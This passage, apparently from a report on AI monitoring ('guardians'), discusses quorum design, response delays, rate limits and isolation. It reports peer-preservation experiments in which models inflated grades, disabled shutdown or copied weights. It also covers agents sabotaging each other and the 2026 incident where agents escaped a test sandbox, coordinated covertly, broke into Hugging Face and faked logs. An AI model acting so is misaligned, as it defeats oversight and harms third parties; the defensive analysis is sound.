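The proof begins with the members' initial votes. Some combinations lead to "yes" and others to "no". If we turn a "yes" combination into a "no" combination by switching one vote at a time, at some point a single member's vote changes the result. If that member then stays silent, the others can't tell the combinations before and after the switch apart, so for at least one of them the result must depend on the order in which messages arrive. Fischer and colleagues show that from any such undecided position, messages can arrive in an order that leads to another undecided position, and this can go on forever.

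Fischer and colleagues add that agreement is still possible in practice despite this. A group can assume realistic limits on message delays, or accept a method that finishes with probability 1 but has no fixed deadline. An endless series of badly timed delays is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

However, an attacker may be able to cause delays on purpose, and congestion can also arise without an attack. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a system with limited capacity, had no other way to coordinate, and flooded it with automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Guardians that send their votes over the same network as the agents they watch could lose contact with each other when they need to act.

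A system with a deadline therefore needs a rule for what to do if the guardians haven't decided by then. If the rule is to leave the agent alone, an attacker can protect a misbehaving agent by delaying the guardians' messages. If the rule is to pause the agent, an attacker can use the same delays to stop innocent ones. Guardians may also act differently from each other if the last vote reaches one just before the deadline and another just after it.

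Disagreement between guardians does little harm when the action is a short pause. A single guardian could pause an agent immediately, and the group could then vote on whether to continue the pause, so the attacker would gain nothing from the time spent voting. The operator would have to limit this power. If the group needs ten seconds to overturn a mistaken pause and each guardian may order six pauses an hour, one false guardian can stop an agent for at most a minute an hour.

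### Choosing the quorum

A low quorum lets a few malicious or mistaken guardians shut down an innocent agent, while a high one lets a few prevent the group from acting at all. Suppose an attacker controls three of ten guardians and always makes them vote the wrong way. Each of the seven honest guardians recognises a real attack 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuses an innocent agent 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

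| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real attack | Chance of shutting down an innocent agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 85% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 48% | Under 0.0001% |
| 8 | 0% | Practically zero |

Five votes out of ten is a good compromise here, but many agreement protocols would require seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, and at least one of those four is honest, so the guardians can never approve two contradictory decisions. This strictness causes few problems when ordinary computers vote. Lamport and colleagues explain that majority voting assumes working machines produce the same output from the same input. But AI guardians may judge the same record differently, and with a quorum of seven, a single honest guardian can prevent action by missing the attack.

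Guardians can avoid this problem by counting the votes separately from deciding whether to act. They can first use the strict rule to establish how each member voted, which requires no judgement, and then act if at least five of those votes favour action.

The table assumes that guardians make independent errors, which is optimistic because language models often make the same mistakes. Guardians with different kinds of data should share fewer mistakes, but Nagaraj and Lee identify a tension between that diversity and voting rules designed to withstand false guardians. A rule that ignores unusual votes protects the group from a liar, but it also ignores a guardian that votes differently because only its data reveals the attack.

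Anthropic tested groups of four agents in a similar situation. Each group discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This suggests that guardians should share their evidence as well as their verdicts, even though reading it takes longer.

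But the evidence guardians share may be false. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped enough for a careful reader to notice contradictions. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time no matter how often the source lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent. Nobody had told the agents that a source might be unreliable, so guardians that are warned might do better.

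### Rescues and freezes on blockchains

Blockchains use Byzantine agreement with real money at stake. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. These computers, called validators on some networks, must agree on each new entry even if some of them are dishonest. Programs on a blockchain can lend, exchange and store money, which is known as decentralised finance. Thieves often exploit flaws in these programs.

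Some thefts leave no time for a response. A blockchain can combine many steps into one transaction that either succeeds completely or has no effect, so nobody can intervene between the first step and the last. Researchers who examined 181 incidents up to 2022 found that 103 of the attacks did not work this way and left defenders some time for a rescue, though it may not always have been enough.

OpenZeppelin's *Four Layers of DeFi Risk* describes several successful responses. In one case, an automated watchdog raised a challenge within 31 seconds, and the network reversed the block of transactions before users lost money. In July 2023, an independent trader's program took $5.4 million from a vulnerable fund before the attacker could, and the trader returned the money the same day. In August 2024, similar traders got ahead of an attack on the Ronin bridge, which moves money between blockchains,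 and recovered about $14 million. The bridge's operators paused it within 40 minutes of the first suspicious activity. OpenZeppelin sells security services and chose these examples, so they do not show how often rescues succeed. The traders in both rescues acted without waiting for a group to vote. But they needed the same abilities as a thief, and less honest traders could have kept the money.

On 22 May 2025, an attacker stole about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Stopping the transfers required Sui's validators to act together. Before they blocked the addresses involved, the attacker moved roughly $61 million, or 27 percent of the total, to another blockchain, Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The freeze saved the other $162 million, which was still on Sui.

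The validators did not need a formal vote for this. Each has a file of addresses whose transactions it will ignore and decides for itself which addresses to list, according to a Sui statement quoted by Chainflow, which runs one of the validators. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators that hold more than two-thirds of the stake, the money committed to running the network. Validators with just over a third of the stake can therefore freeze an address by ignoring its transactions.

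Returning the money required more agreement. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that Sui's developer, Mysten Labs, proposed software that would let a recovery transaction bypass the usual signature checks, but withdrew the proposal within hours after protests. The validators instead voted on whether to return the money. The vote ended on 29 May, a week after the theft, with over 90 percent of the stake in favour, according to Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*.

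The validators' computers agree on ordinary transactions within seconds, but people had to decide whether to freeze this money and what to do with it afterwards. AI guardians might decide faster. They could also copy the use of a quick, reversible freeze and a slower vote on anything permanent. If a risky action requires the guardians' approval in advance, a minority can stop it by withholding approval, much as Sui's validators did.

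The episode also shows why people object to this power, since validators that can freeze a thief's account can freeze anyone else's too. Sui maintained that neither Mysten Labs nor the Sui Foundation could block transactions or control validators, but the foundation had coordinated the freeze. A quorum offers less protection if a single organisation can persuade most guardians to act.

### Models that protect other models

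The table of quorums relies on honest guardians voting to stop any attack they recognise. Experiments in 2026 give reason to doubt that they would. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether AI models would protect each other from being shut down. They gave a model a routine task at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server where that other model was stored. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the instructions didn't ask the model to prevent that.

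All seven models tested sometimes protected another model. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. The tested model could also find out how well the two had worked together in the past. When they had worked well together, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent. Protection was weaker after a bad working relationship but did not disappear. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling it unethical. An open refusal is easier to deal with than hidden protection because the operator can assign another guardian, though this takes time.

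A separate replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less reliable. The replication's rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they repeated their own test of that model.

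The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This points more to a general reluctance to harm colleagues than to loyalty among AI systems, but either would make a model equally unsuitable as a guardian. Within one family of models, smaller versions tended to protect their colleagues more, although the trend was uneven. If other families show the same pattern, operators who choose small models for their speed may get guardians that are less willing to act.

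A guardian may also resist its own removal, which would be a problem if the other guardians had to remove it after an attacker took it over. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked four models to make decisions about their own shutdown. Mentioning another model raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1 to 43 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 percent. But some models complied fully, so operators can test for this tendency and choose models without it.

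In these experiments, the other model faced shutdown or deletion and had usually done nothing worse than poor work. A guardian might be more willing to pause an agent for a few minutes, especially one that was stealing data. Still, Anderson says there is no evidence so far that any of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face tried to report or stop the others, though those agents had no instructions to act as guardians.

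A group of guardians can tolerate some reluctance to act if it varies between them. Suppose there are ten honest guardians and five votes are enough to stop an attack. Each guardian recognises an attack 90 percent of the time but refuses to act on 30 percent of the attacks it recognises. If the refusals are independent, the group stops about 88 percent of attacks. If all ten run the same model and refuse together, the group stops only about 70 percent, and adding more copies of that model would not help.

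### Agents that sabotage each other

Agents can also be too willing to act against each other. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but in some of them one agent had first locked the others out and later let them back in.

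These agents were not guardians and had no rule for deciding whose instructions took priority, but guardians from different companies could end up in a similar position. A bank's guardian might have orders to keep payments moving while a payment network's guardian has orders to block anything suspicious. If each treats the other's interference as an attack, they may disable each other while the real attacker continues. Disguised code would make this worse, because a group that votes on the evidence could punish the wrong member.

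The newer models in Anthropic's experiment usually settled their conflicts within two hours, which is reasonable for a software project but far too slow during an attack. Guardians could save most of that time by knowing in advance who the other guardians are and whose decision prevails. The agents in the experiment had to work this out during the conflict, and many of those that reached a truce then asked a human to step in.

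## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead, breaking into Hugging Face's servers to look for clues. About 95 percent of the agents ran an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

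The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* covers.

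| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 59 days before |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first reach the internet through the package server | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 4 July, late | The agents' traffic knocks out the server | 6 days before |
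| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online | 5 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found in public | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secret data from a Hugging Face server | The break-in |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours after |
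| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts them off | 58 hours after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about its own network | 8.3 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8.5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 9 days after |

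### The alarm that did not stop the test

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Detection had worked two weeks before the break-in, and the diagnosis was correct, if incomplete, but the decision not to stop the run was wrong.

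Scanning a network looks like normal work in a hacking test, so the alarm was weaker evidence than it would have been elsewhere. Information was also scattered across the company. In late May, another team had seen an agent using the message board and going online without permission, but the leaders who handled the next alarm, in July, did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

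Pausing a test does little harm, though. If a break-in at another company is 50 times as bad as needlessly pausing a test, then under the threshold rule for acting on a doubtful warning, the test should be paused whenever the chance of such a break-in is above about 2 percent. The agents had already set up a secret channel and a route into the network, which was good reason to think the chance was above that threshold.

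Stopping that one run would not have been enough. After the server failed on 4 July, staff opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day. They found signs that someone had taken administrator rights on the server. Agents had held those rights since 26 June. Five and a half hours later, staff had a rebuilt server online. They had closed the route to those rights, and the rebuild had wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined, agents were online again. They had a new message board that afternoon.

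The quick repair fixed the server but did not change the agents. OpenAI had trained the experimental model while the old message board was in use, and the training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. New copies of the model therefore started with the same tendencies. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests stopped until somebody in charge understood that the agents were cooperating and going online.

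### Fifty-eight hours inside Hugging Face

The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes, an agent had posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board for other agents to use. Preventing this would have required a response in under 26 minutes. The more serious damage took longer. The agents needed 11.5 hours to get from reading files to running commands, and up to 13 hours more to gain administrator-level control in several groups of servers.

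Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday, so its detection delay and reaction time added up to about 58 hours. How those hours divide between the two is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the discovery, saying that language models sorted the company's security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. But noze reports that several monitoring systems had produced signals while the attack was under way, and that their priority stayed too low for anyone to connect them. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* puts the time before detection at about three days. That is longer than the whole 58 hours, so it can only be rough, but it fits with detection taking most of the time.

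The weekend probably contributed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from four and a half days, including 7,677 from 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed attempts leave traces that a monitor can use, although Hugging Face complained that they also left defenders with far more evidence to interpret. As in the espionage campaign that used Claude, the whole attack took days, although individual steps took seconds. A guardian that had connected the signals within a few hours could still have stopped the agents before they ran any commands.

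Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR classified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one. This happened almost 37 hours before the last recorded action, so Hugging Face faced a much weaker attacker by the time it responded.

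### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had touched. It first tried to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial language models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

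Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished an analysis in hours that would normally take days. It is unclear how much the refusals delayed the company. They affected the investigation more than the detection, which had already happened, but a slow investigation can prolong an attack. Until a company knows which credentials an intruder has copied, it can't be sure that it has revoked them all. Here, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic.

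The outside investigators faced the same obstacle and could not use GPT-5.6 Sol properly until OpenAI switched off its safeguards against hacking for them. The attacking agents had run without those safeguards from the start. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders need access to nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes" of such an attack, as quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

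Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The advice also applies to guardians, because a guardian built on a commercial model might work well in ordinary use and then refuse to read the evidence during an attack. Hugging Face does not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. If a provider relaxed them for anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would make the same claim.

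### The week before OpenAI knew

Nearly six days passed between the agents' last action inside Hugging Face and OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server.

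The four days between the announcement and the discovery mattered because only OpenAI could shut the agents down. Hugging Face could lock them out of its own systems, but after it did, agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network. If the two companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

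OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43, while staff were investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor. By 15:59 the agents had full control of an underlying machine. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned task. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, which was 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm.

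Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with that family of experimental models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### What the 1,200 agents did

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but the researchers state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

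OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 100 of them in the busiest hour. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. The messages may have spread so well because they offered agents help with their work, unlike those in the mind-virus experiments.

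Some agents objected. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, though it kept using stolen access. When an agent suggested using a hijacked system to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. The group came closest to policing itself when, according to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

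Most objections had little effect. One agent had doubts about attacking Hugging Face and paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived. Guardians that act unless somebody objects could make the same mistake if they allow less time than an objector needs to read the proposal.

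None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and investigators found only a handful that even considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. No one had asked the agents to watch each other. If they had decided independently, this result would put the chance that any one of them reports such an attack below about 0.25 percent. The evidence is weaker than that because nearly all of them ran the same model and read the same messages.

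A model assigned to monitor other agents may behave quite differently. After the incident, OpenAI ran its Codex reviewer on some of the recorded runs, and in each one it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Together, these results suggest that specialised monitors are a better choice than relying on ordinary agents to report each other.

A specialised monitor can still be too sympathetic to the agent it reviews. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

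### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have been in time?

OpenAI now runs monitors that read the agents' reasoning during tests like this one. OpenAI says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have left enough time for even a slow response, since staff took less than six hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They worked hard to fake records of their actions, but METR found no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. Future agents may be more careful, especially if they learn that monitors read their reasoning.

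However, OpenAI made this estimate after using its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. In a hacking test, the monitors could also raise many false alarms about behaviour that the test calls for.

The faked records are another reason for caution, because they could have misled a monitor that relied only on the recorded actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it studied, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All of the fakes were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts.

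Paging staff would have helped only if they had then decided to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff received an alarm, traced it to the right agents and let them continue. OpenAI's better monitors may therefore matter less than its new rule that responders should pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a severe alert.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and it had a reason for part of this. The filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking would have blocked ExploitGym, so OpenAI could not have measured what the models were able to do. The filters would also have flagged agents for doing what the test required. The models also ran without the instructions OpenAI normally gives them. In later experiments, restoring these instructions along with the rest of the customer set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in the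 largest case by a factor of more than 100.

The lack, in these tests, of monitors that read agents' reasoning is harder to justify. OpenAI already used such monitors for most of its internal coding work. A monitor that only alerts staff does not block an agent or change its instructions, so OpenAI could have used one here and still measured the models' full hacking ability.

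## Delays, limits and separation that slow an attack

Guardians can also stop an attack in time if it takes longer. An operator can make an agent wait before it acts, limit how much it does in an hour, take away its most dangerous permissions or cut its connections to other agents. These measures have to be in place before an attack starts, and most of them slow honest agents too.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

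If a bank holds every transfer for a minute instead of carrying it out immediately, a guardian has a minute to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an irreversible act can be stopped if it is delayed for longer than the guardian takes to detect and react to it. In their trading example, detection and reaction together take 3.55 seconds on average.

A delay of 3.55 seconds would still be too short, because detection often takes longer than average. If the guardian's readings follow a bell curve, it would catch only about 60 percent of attacks with that delay and would need about ten seconds to catch 99 percent.

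These figures assume that evidence keeps arriving during the wait. If a hijacked agent requests one forged payment and then does nothing, checking the request a hundred times reveals no more than checking it once. The wait can still allow time for a slower, better check. The monitor that reasons for 33 seconds could read the invoice, or an employee could phone the supplier. The right delay therefore depends on who checks. A minute is enough for most AI monitors, but even 24 hours may be too short for a person if the delay starts on a Friday evening.

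Some delays barely inconvenience honest users. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's database in 9 seconds, faster than ALIGN's planned response time. A storage service can hide deleted data immediately but keep it for a week, so the user doesn't have to wait and the company can still reverse the deletion. Payments are harder to delay because somebody is waiting for the money.

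### Time locks on money

Many blockchain programs have a time lock, a rule that an approved change takes effect only after a fixed wait. Users can inspect the change in the meantime and withdraw their money if they don't like it.

A required wait protects nobody if it comes at the wrong point or nobody reads the proposal. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a malicious proposal to Beanstalk, a decentralised finance project whose emergency procedure required a one-day wait. Nobody stopped the proposal during that day. The attacker then borrowed enough voting power to approve it and carried it out in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A wait between the vote and its execution would have given people a chance to see that something was wrong.

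Time locks can also delay repairs. In September 2021, a faulty update caused the lending program Compound to give away tens of millions of dollars in tokens. The developers soon learned of the fault, but Compound's rules required about a week to approve and install any correction. A better rule would let a guardian pause payouts immediately and would delay only changes that release money or add permissions.

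Several networks built on top of Ethereum hold withdrawals for about a week so that anyone can challenge a false one. Customers who don't want to wait can pay a fee to a third party, which advances the money and collects the withdrawal when the week ends. The delay still protects the network, and the third party also has a reason to check the withdrawal.

Banks can also delay only suspicious payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most customers don't have to wait, but the bank gets extra time only to react, because it must first notice the suspicious payment.

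None of these cases shows how much theft time locks prevent overall. A thief who gives up because of the wait leaves no record.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Stock exchanges have tried much shorter delays, known as speed bumps. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so that fast traders can't exploit prices it is about to update. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reviews the evidence. After regulators approved IEX as a national exchange, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, which makes trading cheaper. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed only orders that would trade immediately against an existing offer. One study found that trading became harder across the market afterwards, while another found no market-wide effect.

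*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* also reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could pay for faster technology. Delaying one side of the trade reduced this spending by only about 20 percent, and delaying everyone made no difference. If everyone waits equally long, the fastest trader still arrives first. An operator of guardians should therefore delay the agents' actions but not the guardians' commands.

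The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied two investments that track the S&P 500 and whose prices briefly drift apart. In 2005, a typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds before somebody traded it away. By 2011, after traders had spent heavily on speed, it lasted 7 milliseconds, but the profit from a typical gap had hardly changed. Under the proposed batch auctions, an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price, so a trader would gain almost nothing by arriving slightly earlier within a batch.

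Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, partly to match practice abroad.

Batches might also help guardians by letting a monitor compare all the agents' orders before any of them takes effect. But the mass sale in Wang and Saxena's simulated market took four minutes, so a batch would have to last minutes to reveal it, and few traders would accept that delay.

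### Limits on how fast an agent may act

A rate limit lets the first act go ahead immediately but restricts how many can follow, so the damage before a guardian responds is at most the limit multiplied by the response time. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. At that rate, the agent would have deleted about 14,000 files before a guardian with a 30-second response time stopped it. A limit of one deletion a second would have reduced that to 30.

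The limit has to count files, not commands, because one command can delete a whole folder. The limit can't stop a single post from leaking a secret.

Limits on individual agents can also add up to far more than the operator intended. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. If each agent places one maximum-size order, the company has committed $2.5 million, ten times what it can tolerate, and no agent has broken its limit. The paper proposes a shared budget for the whole group. Every irreversible act uses up part of it, and acts that are harder to undo use up more. An attacker could exhaust the budget on purpose to stop the honest agents from buying anything, but that would usually cost the company less than $2.5 million in bad orders.

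On a public network, an attacker can get around a per-agent limit by running more agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions that researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. That is an average of 88 agents each, so a limit of ten messages an hour per agent would allow the average owner 880. A limit per owner would be much stricter, but it would require a reliable way to tell who owns each agent.

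### Removing permissions

Removing an agent's ability to make payments prevents it from making fraudulent ones, however slowly its guardians respond. Nagaraj and Lee recommend giving a coding agent read-only access to files and no passwords for live systems. For a customer-service agent, they suggest removing the ability to make payments and blacking out personal data before the agent sees it.

They argue that this also makes the agent a less attractive target. In their model, the rate of catastrophic acts depends on how much the agent can do and how hard attackers try, and attackers try less when there is less to gain. Halving the agent's exposure therefore cuts the rate to a quarter. If attackers want to do damage regardless of the reward, halving exposure only halves the rate.

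Permissions work only if the system checks them when the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a spending limit of $20,000. During a long negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A guardian that revokes an attacker's permission during an attack would fail in the same way if the system didn't check the permission again.

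The main drawback of tightly restricting an agent is that it becomes less useful. Reid and colleagues think tightly restricted agents are well suited to narrow jobs such as processing claims. An agent that pays invoices must keep the permission to pay, so its operator has to rely on delays and limits instead.

### Splitting a fleet into separate parts

If an attack spreads from agent to agent, an operator can slow or stop it by separating the agents. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, and each compromised agent has a 0.015 percent chance of compromising each of the others. Each then compromises an average of 1.5 others, which is the attack's reproduction number, R. If the attack starts with one agent, the tenth round of infections would add about 58 victims on average.

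If the agents are split into two isolated halves, each compromised agent can reach only half as many others, so R falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out after an average of four victims, including the first. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, splitting a fleet into m equal parts divides R by m.

The model assumes that all agents are identical, that each can reach every other, and that nothing replaces the links the operator cuts. The last assumption matters most. It suits a worm like Slammer, which tried addresses at random and would have wasted half its attempts on addresses it could not reach. But an agent that sends its plan to three other agents can choose all three from its own half. R then stays at 1.5, and the attack spreads as fast as it did before the cut until it runs out of victims.

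In another chapter, Nagaraj and Lee assume that splitting a fleet does not change R within each part. The split then only limits the size of the outbreak. With R at 1.5, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 58 percent of an undivided fleet, or 29 percent of one split in two.

Even when splitting reduces R to 0.75, the margin is fairly small, because an attacker who makes each attempt a third more effective brings R back to 1. With four parts, R would be 0.375, and the attacker would have to make each attempt 2.7 times as effective to bring it back to 1. An attacker who can break into every part separately doesn't need the attack to cross between them, so the parts need different passwords and, ideally, different software suppliers.

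The operator also has to separate the agents' conversations, because an attack may spread through messages that persuade other agents to join in, as well as through shared passwords and tools. Nagaraj and Lee give an example where R is 0.8 for the technical route and 0.4 for messages. Neither route could sustain an outbreak by itself, but together they give an R of 1.2. If R for messages alone were 1.2, an outbreak that took off would reach at least 31 percent of the agents, no matter how finely the operator had divided the technical network.

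OpenAI's agents found each other through a shared package server, which showed how easily separation can fail. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing agents into compartments that communicate only through monitored gateways. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly contact one with access to private data. Guardians would then have one place to watch, but attackers could also try to break through there, as they could at the package server.

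### Circuit breakers and delays proposed for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that get stricter in stages. If a group of agents suddenly starts making many more transactions, the system would first charge them more per transaction or limit how often they can use its services. If that is not enough, it could pause all non-essential activity across the system. Taking over an unusual share of computing power or creating new tools very quickly could also trigger a response. Analysts would review each halt, and full activity would resume only after they had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

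If the first stage is too weak to stop an attack, it uses up time needed for the next stage. An attack that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows more than elevenfold during 30 seconds of higher fees that fail to slow it.

Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They are concerned about markets where many shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once, then all leave for the next one when that seller raises its price. A delay would give sellers and regulators time to respond, but it could make the swings worse if the agents all act on old prices when it ends. A safer design would make each agent recheck the price and confirm its choice after the delay.

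Both are only proposals. Tomašev and colleagues say that researchers still need to build and evaluate prototypes of such markets, and Reid and colleagues don't specify the length of the delay or measure its effect. The closest test is Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which a ten-minute freeze on new orders prevented the AI traders from deepening a crash.

Reid and colleagues find that nobody can currently impose such a freeze across several platforms, and that the legal position of an operator who tried would be unclear.

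### Pressure to remove the limits

A company whose agents wait ten seconds may lose customers to one whose agents do not. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks add cost and delay, which could drive the safer agents out of the market. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

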